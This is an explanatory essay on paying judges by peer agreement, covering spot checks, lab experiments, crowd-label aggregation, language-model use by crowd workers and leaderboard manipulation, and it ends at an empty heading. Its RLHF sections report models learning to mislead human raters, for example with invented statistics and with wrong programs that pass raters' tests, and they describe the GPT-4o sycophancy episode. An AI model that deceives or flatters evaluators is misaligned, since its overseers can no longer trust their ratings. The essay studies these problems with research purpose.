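With an evaluator who is right 55% of the time, honest work raises Ana's expected bonus by 3 cents even if the payer checks every piece, which is less than the 5 cents it costs her. A larger bonus can solve that problem as long as the evaluator does better than chance, so an evaluator can be less accurate than the judges and still motivate them. But if the work is too hard for any trusted evaluator to assess better than chance, no bonus can motivate honest work.

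The problem gets worse if the evaluator also relies on length. Suppose the evaluator can't judge the work, but calls 70% of long pieces "good" and 30% of short ones. Ana would then match the evaluator 70% of the time by reporting length and 50% of the time by reporting her honest opinion. Raising the bonus would only strengthen her incentive to report length. Gao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a judge who is certain to be checked would rather make the effort to judge the work. That assumption is reasonable for TAs and student essays, but doubtful when the contributor is more capable than everyone available to check.

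### A dispute over the comparison

The 2016 paper was subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown dropped that subtitle in the 2020 version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues dispute the original claim in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024). They measure a peer prediction scheme by the share of tasks a payer would have to check against ground truth to motivate judges as well as the scheme does.

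Xu and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues hold the bonus fixed. Doubling the bonus halves the number of checks needed, so the payer in the example could check about 10% of the pieces with a $2 bonus. The objection is fair when the bonus is money, but less so when it is course marks, which a teacher cannot increase at will. Xu and colleagues also object that the payer in the model pays for each piece separately. Ranking the judges and paying them by rank often motivates effort at a lower cost.

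In their simulations, 50 judges labelled 500 tasks and were paid by rank. At a moderately high level of effort, output agreement motivated judges better than checking 60% of the tasks, while the multi-task scheme did slightly worse than checking 50%. Yet output agreement is the scheme that pays most when everyone always says "good". It did well in the simulations because the judges always reported honestly, and those who made no effort answered at random, so they had nothing to agree on. The simulations therefore show how well each scheme detects individual laziness when no cheap signal exists.

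Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism may be very strong where there are signals that take little effort to judge. They give the example of people who rate chatbot answers, who can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

### Cancelling a known cheap signal

If the payer knows what the cheap signal is, a small change to the multi-task rule removes its advantage. When the signal is length, the payer chooses separate pieces of the same length as the shared one. Reports from judges who go by length then match as often on the separate pieces as on the shared piece, so those judges earn nothing. Honest judges still earn 18 cents if length is unrelated to quality.

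Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) generalized this idea in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. In their scheme, judges report their opinion of the work's quality and, optionally, the verdicts a more superficial reading would give. The scheme then pays them for what each level of care adds to the levels below it.

In Kong and Schoenebeck's worked example, ten judges grade essays on length, writing style and quality, and good writing usually accompanies good content. They calculate how much one judge's observations reveal about another's, and find that length and writing style alone provide about 99% of the information that a careful reading provides. A scheme that paid equally for all information would therefore give judges almost no reason to read carefully. To make careful reading worthwhile, the payer has to value a unit of information about quality some 760 times as highly as one about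 writing style. Even then, the cheapest arrangement is for the two judges who find reading easiest to read carefully and the other eight to do nothing.

The scheme assumes that careful judges know what careless ones would say. That is plausible for an essay, since anyone who has read it closely has also seen its grammar. The scheme also needs at least two judges who find the most careful reading worth the effort, so it doesn't help if nobody can assess the work. And the payer has to identify every cheap signal that matters, or learn them from many reports. If the payer corrects for length but overlooks a confident tone, Ana and Ben can switch to reporting tone. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) therefore calls this approach a partial solution.

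### AI-written reports as a cheap signal

Judges who ask the same chatbot for a verdict will tend to agree with one another, even if they never look at the work. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, treat such verdicts as a low-effort signal that the payer can reproduce. The payer has a language model label the same items, then applies the multi-task rule only among items that the model labeled the same way, so workers who merely copy the model should earn little.

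To test this, Zhang and colleagues took real labels from crowd workers and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and others nearly always gave the most common label. On comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, a genuine worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time under the new rule and 70% of the time under the ordinary one. In the least favourable tenth of the mixtures of workers and cheats, the figure was at most about 77% under the new rule and at most 43% under the ordinary one, which is worse than a coin toss. The improvement was much smaller on labels for toxic comments, from 89% to 91%.

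The method works best when the payer uses the same model as the cheating workers. Even then, two sets of answers from one model remain correlated after the payer controls for a third set, so the method doesn't remove all of the cheap signal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule can detect workers who copy or guess on some items. Catching those who form an honest opinion and then blend it with the model's may take many checks against ground truth.

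Their method also assumes that human judgment is the standard to aim for, and they warn that it could reward the wrong agreement if models far surpass people. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model is always right. All the items it labels "good" are then good, and honest judges with independent errors match as often on different items as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Judges who are right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes would earn 32 cents, because once the payment excludes agreement explained by the model's labels, only shared errors are left to reward.

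## Experiments that paid people by peer agreement

When a payment scheme has several equilibria, theory can't show which one people will settle on. Alice Gao, who later led the work on spot checks, studied this with a different team in the first controlled experiment on peer prediction, reported in *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014). They recruited 1,988 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play 861 games of about five minutes each.

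Players imagined that they were children collecting candy at one of two kinds of house. M&M's made up 20% of the candy at one kind and 70% at the other, and the rest was gummy bears. Players didn't know which kind of house they were at. Each saw one candy drawn at random and reported its type to a clown, who had no way to check. The candy stands for a judge's private opinion, and the house for the true quality of the work.

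Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see the payment table and a summary of one another's past reports. Each player earned a dollar plus their average reward per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. The researchers tried four payment rules.

| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all always give the same report | Games that ended in coordinated reports | Games that ended in honesty |
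|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching pays, and "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% | About 5% |
| 2. Matching pays the same for either candy | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% | Under 4% |
| 3. Unanimous groups gain if one player switches | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% | None |
| 4. Unanimous groups earn very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone said "M&M's" whatever they had received rose from 8% to about 46%. Under the second rule, simple output agreement, many groups settled on "gummy bear", the slightly more common candy, and some players said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. The researchers had hoped that players would struggle to choose between two equally profitable answers.

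The last two rules stopped most of the coordination without making players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random reporting, perhaps because they couldn't tell what the complicated payment table rewarded.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them reported honestly throughout. Only about 15% did so under the first rule, 20% under the third and 16% under the fourth. Every player could see their candy and report it without effort, so the low honesty under these rules came from the players' financial incentives, not from a lack of ability or information.

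The experiment made coordination unusually easy, because the same players met round after round. Honest reporting also took no effort, which favours a flat fee. By contrast, someone paid a flat fee to grade a long essay has little reason to read it first. Kong and colleagues add that the researchers told players only the payoffs, whereas a real payer would also encourage them to be honest. Because the flat-fee players never saw anyone else's reports, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule.

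### Telling people that honesty pays

Several other experiments found that truth serums improved people's answers. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for online workers who analysed written or visual material. Workers did better than chance overall, though their results depended heavily on task difficulty. According to Lehmann, workers offered a truth serum were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule.

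Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and technical terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Participants paid according to the Bayesian truth serum claimed to recognise fewer items than those paid a flat fee, and were better at spotting the invented ones. In some experiments, the researchers also paid people for every item they claimed to recognise. This led flat-fee participants to exaggerate, but the truth serum removed almost all the exaggeration.

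In another of their experiments, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. With the truth serum, the hypothetical figure was 47%.

However, in most of these experiments, the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain how the truth serum worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". Anyone who believes the statement should respond the same way whatever formula the researchers use, or even if they use none. Comparing these participants with a flat-fee group therefore tests the effect of the statement, not the truth serum.

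In an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017), which Lehmann also reviews, online workers reported the results of coin flips and dice rolls and were paid more for reporting heads and high numbers. Telling them that an algorithm could detect and reward truthfulness reduced exaggeration. Showing them their truth-serum scores during the task made little further difference, so the statement seems to account for most of the reduction.

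The statement may also be untrue. The truth serum rewards honesty only on average, and only if its assumptions hold. Lehmann describes a survey of energy experts in which forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, earned high scores. Experts who honestly expected a rise between those ranges would have received a negative score. People answering a short survey may believe the researchers, but participants who depend on a network for income can compare the promise with their actual pay.

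### Experiments that test the mechanism

*Trick or Treat* avoids this problem because it showed players the payments without claiming that honesty would maximise them. Weaver and Prelec's third experiment also avoids it, because participants saw their score after each question but received no promise about honesty. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. This suggests that people can learn from the scores themselves, although Frank and colleagues found that scores had little benefit among people who had already been told that honesty would maximise their payments.

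Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) tested the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching another person's answer when that answer is rare, on peer grading in a real class. They explained its basic features to one group of students. Lehmann reports a small but statistically significant improvement in the quality of the grades, but it isn't clear whether the students understood the mechanism. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that bonuses based on the same scheme raised the accuracy of answers by up to 80%, though that was the largest gain in a set of experiments.

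The clearest test that found a benefit comes from *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025). In the first study, 210 students in the United States saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. For each pair, they guessed which box the computer had secretly chosen as the "actual" one. They could guess straight away, or first count the zeros in a grid of digits to earn a look at one ball from the actual box.

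Participants in the peer betting group earned the percentage of other people who picked the same box, minus a percentage announced in advance for that box. In one pair, the announced figure for Box Q was 60%. If 82% of the others picked Q, a participant who picked Q earned 22p and one who picked the other box lost 22p. The researchers explained this rule in full but did not suggest that honesty was the best strategy.

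To see why looking pays, suppose 80% of the balls in Box Q are yellow, compared with 40% in the other box. Someone who draws a yellow ball has reason to think Q is the actual box, and therefore that more than 60% of other people will draw yellow and pick Q. If everyone else looks and reports honestly, looking raises a participant's expected earnings on this pair from nothing to about 8p.

Compared with a flat fee, peer betting increased the share of participants who did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points, and paying them for picking the actual box increased it by 23 points. Most people who saw a ball picked the box it pointed to, however they were paid. Peer betting therefore improved the answers by motivating effort, and it didn't have to overcome any temptation to lie.

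The scheme is still vulnerable to coordination. It cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer, but if 99% choose Box Q, each of those participants earns 39p whatever the balls show. Participants had little chance to discover this in a nine-minute experiment.

In a second study, Baillon and colleagues asked 642 students in the United Kingdom about situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. Participants in the betting group saw the previous week's percentages and bet on whether the new ones would be higher or lower. They were about 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to admit to having been in each situation than participants paid a flat fee. Showing the old percentages without the bets made no significant difference.

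The researchers couldn't observe what people had done, so they couldn't be certain that the extra admissions were true. A participant who expected admissions to rise could profit by admitting to something that had never happened. The effect also disappeared when the questions asked whether the situation had occurred at least twice instead of at least once. Lehmann notes that a very similar scheme, the Bayesian market, had no effect on truthfulness in another study.

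People don't always respond as the theory predicts, even when the incentives are fully explained. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a leading scoring rule for beliefs by asking participants to report a probability they already knew. When participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of the reports were wrong. Peer-based schemes are harder still, because participants also have to predict what other people will do.

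In the experiments that tested the mechanism, peer payment did harm when honesty was effortless and a fixed group could learn to coordinate, but it helped when people had to work for their information and had little opportunity to coordinate. That pattern fits the theory, but no single experiment varied effort and the opportunity to coordinate separately.

### Predicting better forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for questions that nobody can settle in time, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. To test it, the researchers gave ten forecasting tasks with checkable answers to 1,284 people recruited online.

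The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One had no incentive for accuracy, and another earned more for forecasts that were closer to the truth. The third earned more for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The third group was about as accurate as the group scored against the truth, and both were more accurate than the group without an incentive. Participants scored against superforecasters also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those scored against the truth.

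The superforecasters were better at the task than the people being scored. Looking for the right answer was therefore a good way for an ordinary participant to predict a superforecaster's answer, because the superforecaster had probably found it. The researchers also scored the superforecasters against the true outcomes, so the participants' scores still depended indirectly on ground truth. In this respect, the experiment is more like a spot check by a trusted evaluator than a comparison between equals.

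Overseers of a more capable AI system face the reverse situation, because the contributor is the strongest participant and there may be no better judges whose opinions the overseers can try to predict. If they predict one another instead, an overseer who notices a subtle flaw may do better to keep quiet, like the player who recognised the Iberian lynx.

Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, that figure rises to 61%. Even when someone finds it, the team's median may not move unless that person convinces many of the others.

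The researchers also had two teams of superforecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar. This shows the method is practical, but two teams with similar training and sources could make the same mistakes.

### When people have nothing to reveal

Paying participants can't elicit knowledge they don't have. Mandal and colleagues (2020) tried to test whether peer prediction improves forecasts, but according to Lehmann, every group's average error was worse than random guessing would produce. This result is therefore weak evidence about the payment scheme. Lehmann notes six cases in the literature where participants did barely better than chance.

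The same difficulty affects the "surprisingly popular" rule for finding an informed minority. The rule gave the right answer more often than a majority vote in tests by Prelec and colleagues. Later studies found little or no advantage, and in some of them participants knew so little about the questions that there was hardly any informed minority.

These experiments mostly measure how judges respond to small payments over minutes or, at most, a few hours. Except in peer grading, they rarely include a contributor, let alone one more capable than the judges. A candy or a coloured ball can't adapt to the judges' weaknesses as a paid miner can. In the first version of *Trick or Treat*, players gained only 59 cents by coordinating on "M&M's" instead of reporting honestly, yet nearly half of the groups did so within 20 rounds without exchanging messages.

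## Crowd workers as labellers and as raters of AI answers

A common way to get reliable labels is to give each item to several workers and combine their answers. A buyer who knew how accurate each worker was could give more weight to the answers of the better workers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate that accuracy from the answers alone. They were thinking of patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may never be available.

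### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third worker, Carl, each label thousands of chatbot answers as correct or incorrect, and half of the answers are correct. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The buyer sees only the labels, not these accuracies. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the answers, Ana and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 56%.

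The buyer starts by treating the majority label as the truth. Ana matches the majority 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Carl 70%. Carl's first estimate is too high because his own vote helps to make the majority. The buyer then uses these estimates to work out how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to the workers who seem more accurate, and re-estimates everyone's accuracy from the result. After many repetitions, the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 60%.

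When Ben and Carl both disagree with Ana, the method now uses Ana's label, which is right in 60% of such cases. The final labels are 90% accurate, compared with 88% for a majority vote.

The full method estimates an error matrix for each worker, which gives the probability of each possible report for each possible true answer (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). The matrix can therefore represent a worker who accepts half of all wrong answers but never rejects a right one.

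The same agreement rates would arise if Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carl 40%. Nothing in the labels rules this out, so the buyer has to assume that workers usually beat chance. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time. If a contributor has learned to fool most of the workers, that assumption leads the buyer to the wrong solution.

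### When most workers share an error

The method also assumes that workers' errors are independent, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states formally. Suppose there are now five workers. Ana and Ben check every answer carefully, and each is right 90% of the time. The other three call an answer correct whenever it sounds confident, which gives the right label 60% of the time.

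Those three always agree, so they form the majority on every item and their estimated error rate is zero. Ana and Ben match them only 58% of the time, so the method rates the two careful workers as barely better than chance. Repeating the calculation changes nothing, because the estimates are already consistent with one another. The buyer ends up with labels that are 60% accurate but have an estimated accuracy of 100%. If pay depends on estimated accuracy, the careless workers also earn the most.

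The buyer cannot tell from the labels why the three agree. They may be unable to spot the errors, they may not be trying, or they may have arranged to copy one another. A test on items with known answers would expose them in each case, if the buyer can find such items.

In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tried several popular methods of this kind and found that the methods heavily overestimated the accuracy of the combined labels when the labels were poor. Their own method reduces this bias, but their proof that it converges on the right accuracies assumes that most workers report truthfully.

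A plain majority vote can even do better than Dawid and Skene's method, which gives each worker a single error matrix for all items and so cannot represent workers who are experts on one type of item and know nothing about another. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example with such workers in which the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially fast, a rate Dawid and Skene's method cannot achieve.

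The problem has returned with AI judges, which often share training data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), seven AI judges from different model families supplied about as much evidence as two independent judges would. On one of four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the labels right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. The method did slightly better than the majority vote elsewhere, but it could not recover information that the judges had not supplied.

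Newer methods try to model the shared error directly. *CARE* (2026) looks for hidden factors, such as wordiness, that push all the judges in the same direction. *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations of agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive. New judgments can separate the two only if they come from someone without the bias.

### How much crowd work machines do

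Workers who consult the same chatbot are an obvious source of shared errors. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how many workers use one. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They then trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and summaries written by ChatGPT. The classifier marked between 33% and 46% of the workers' 46 summaries as machine-written, depending on how much certainty the researchers required. It marked none of the five that workers had typed without pasting anything.

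A follow-up on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, found a rate of language model use of around 30% (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). The study also tested ways to discourage this use on 720 people. Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and showing them the text as an image they could not copy, lowered the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Self-reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 workers whose summaries showed clear signs of machine use admitted it.

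The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% in the human ones, but they resembled one another much more closely. They may suit a buyer who wants a good summary, but someone who pays for several independent opinions may get much the same opinion each time.

Summarising is unusually tempting to delegate to a model, and later estimates of model use vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each platform. From records of typing and pasting, they suspected machine help in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had no ground truth for who had used a model, and pasted text does not prove it, but detection errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered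 data quality.

The best evidence on crowd workers' everyday use of AI comes from their chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions were made with its help. This rate showed no detectable rise over more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

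Those figures could be too low, because three-quarters of the people who donated their histories also used other AI services, and the researchers could not see that use. They could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The figures do not cover Mechanical Turk.

Researchers on Prolific act as judges because they approve or reject each submission before the worker is paid. They approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as the rest. Sixty of the assisted submissions were for tasks whose instructions explicitly forbade AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. The workers could mostly have done these tasks themselves but used AI to save effort. The researchers did not know who had produced the answers.

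*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed machine-written responses. Most of the 44 relied on a style that seemed machine-like or on suspiciously fast work, and only five used automatic detectors. The most experienced researchers reported the problem more often, which suggests that others had missed it. Nine respondents admitted using AI to answer the survey.

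Writing style can't reveal the use of a language model when the answer is a rating or a ticked box, and Sehgal and colleagues found such answers in about half of the assisted submissions. A buyer can instead look for patterns across many labels. Zhang and colleagues' method does this by rewarding workers only for agreement beyond what a language model's own labels explain. They also tested Dawid and Skene's method on the same mixtures of real workers and simulated cheats. When the task was to compare chatbot answers, Dawid and Skene's method ranked a genuine worker above a cheat 68% of the time, against 85% for the new method. The older method did well when few cheats used a language model and much worse as their number grew, as expected from the example of the three careless workers. When all the cheats guess or repeat a favourite answer, the older method is often better.

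### Raters whom a model learned to persuade

In the cases above, the workers could usually have given a good answer themselves. Rating AI output is harder, because the model may know more than the rater or be good at seeming to. The ratings also change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate people's ratings, and then train the first model to score well with it. The AI system is the contributor, and its reward depends on how well it convinces a judge.

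*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects raters, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 raters through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

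Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment on the passages and $1.50 for an incorrect one. On the programs, they earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and did not tell raters whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's evaluations of arguments about these passages. The other was more general and imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two chatbot answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

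| Result after RLHF | Passages, specialised reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real accuracy | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

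The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise is not due to harder questions. With the specialised reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

Lack of effort does not explain the result either. Raters used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions. On the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The students also had relevant skills, but not enough ability to find the errors in the time allowed. On the passages they lacked information too, since few people can read several thousand words in three minutes.

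RLHF had changed the answers in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found the invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, and some of these programs passed every test a rater wrote.

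Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on real correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled raters far less often. The other models therefore misled raters because they had learned to exploit the particular weaknesses of their own reward, not because of training itself.

### A dispute over the training

The experiment became a standard example of a danger in ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. The program had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model did not receive the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter about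 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text.

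According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers considered limited information a realistic part of the design, because people with little time cannot check a long source. That fairly describes many raters, but it does not explain why the model itself had to answer without the passage, which the original paper had not mentioned.

Chandna and colleagues' critique is also limited, because they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the program truncated about a third of the problems and allowed only brief solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has yet shown how much of the effect this explains.

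The original ratings still measure what happened to people who judged those models, but the claim that standard RLHF produces such models is now much weaker. Together, the two studies suggest a more specific risk. When the model could not find the right answer and the judge could not check it, the model could earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive. Once both had the passage, answering correctly became an easier way to earn the reward. The problem was missing information, which a developer can sometimes supply without finding a more capable judge.

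### Confidence, flattery and expertise

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long, all features that are easy to add to a wrong answer. One of these studies, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found that a more assertive style made crowd workers perceive fewer factual errors. The workers may have lacked the knowledge to check the facts, or not made the effort.

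Raters may not hold firm opinions. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people on Prolific chose the better of two AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen answer with the rejected one before asking participants about their choice. Participants often failed to notice, and some gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Even those who later described the trick had missed it in most of their trials. Either the participants were not paying close attention or the two answers seemed equally good to them, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

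Rewarding what users like can also produce sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. The best-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

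The users had no reason to lie, and they could easily say what they enjoyed. But each rated a reply before knowing whether its advice was good, and because people enjoy being agreed with, what they wanted from the conversation was somewhat different from accuracy.

OpenAI's account also includes a small comparison of expert and lay judges. Trials with ordinary users had favoured the update, while some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called that the wrong decision. One episode is weak evidence, and the experts had only a vague impression.

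Experts can disagree too. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, both ordinary and expert raters compared chatbot answers. A person's labels gave more information about GPT-4's labels than one expert's labels gave about another's. A buyer who picked judges for their agreement could therefore prefer the language model to the experts. Wen and colleagues found that some training in programming was not enough to protect raters, but they did not compare raters of different skill, so their results cannot show how much expertise would have protected them.

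### Public votes as a reward for laboratories

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, turns such preferences into a public contest. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then names the models. The laboratories are the contributors and the voters are the judges. The reward is a high place in a ranking that, as Wen and colleagues note, companies use to evaluate, train and advertise their models. Voters are not paid for agreeing with one another, so they have no reason to guess the majority's opinion. They also have little reason to check an answer, and Wen and colleagues suggest that many spend only about a minute on it.

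The site summarises the votes with a rating like those used in chess. If two models have ratings A and B, the formula predicts that the first will win a vote with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B - A)/400)).

A 100-point lead in the rating means winning 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. The rating measures which answers voters prefer, so it reflects correctness only as far as they can recognise it.

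A laboratory can benefit from the noise in these ratings by testing many versions and publishing only the highest-rated one. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions, each in about 1,200 votes against well-matched opponents. Chance would typically move each rating by about 10 points, so the highest of the 27 would be around 20 points too high. New votes after release would remove that advantage, but not one gained by choosing the version whose style voters like most.

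In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In their experiments, training on data from the site improved a model's results on similar prompts by up to 112%. The site's operators replied that the paper contained errors, that they had published their policy on pre-release testing, and that any developer could submit models.

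Meta's release had already shown how much selection for votes can raise a model's rank. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they intended it, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to judge, and tightened their rules. Since 2024 they had also offered a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, two signals that are easy to produce.

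Some voters may also vote dishonestly to change the result. The site hides the models' names, but in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. They calculated that an attacker who could do this would need roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues needed only hundreds of votes in simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes. Their attacker voted in every contest, including those without the favoured model, because a defeat for a close rival also helps. Both studies measured what an attacker could do, and neither found that a laboratory had done it. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators on defences, including limits on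 how fast a person can vote, tests to exclude bots and a login requirement.

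## Bittensor: paying validators for agreement

Bittensor's validators, unlike Chatbot Arena's voters, earn more the closer their scores are to their peers' scores. This scheme is similar to output agreement, and it has run for a long time with real money. The scores are recorded on a public blockchain, so outsiders can study how the validators behave.

### Roles and rewards

According to Maymin, each subnet can have up to 256 miners and validators. The subnet's owner decides what work the miners do and how validators should score it. Token holders who back a validator with their stake receive part of its earnings, after a commission.

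Bittensor's *Emissions* sets out the current rules. By default, only the 128 participants with the most stake can score miners, and each needs stake worth at least 1,000 tokens. Every subnet has its own token. A validator's voting power on a subnet comes from its stake in that token plus its stake in TAO, the network's main currency, which counts at a steep discount. The network pays out once an epoch, normally 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes.

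The split of 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the owner is now only the default. An upgrade in October 2026 let owners change the split once a week, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*. They can take up to 33% for themselves and give validators up to 50%, but must leave at least 33% for miners.

How much new TAO a subnet attracts depends mainly on the market price of its token. This gives outsiders some influence, since investors may sell the token of a subnet that does useless work, which would cost its validators money. But each subnet has only one price, so no one can tell from it which miners deserved their pay or which validators scored them badly.

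### From scores to payments

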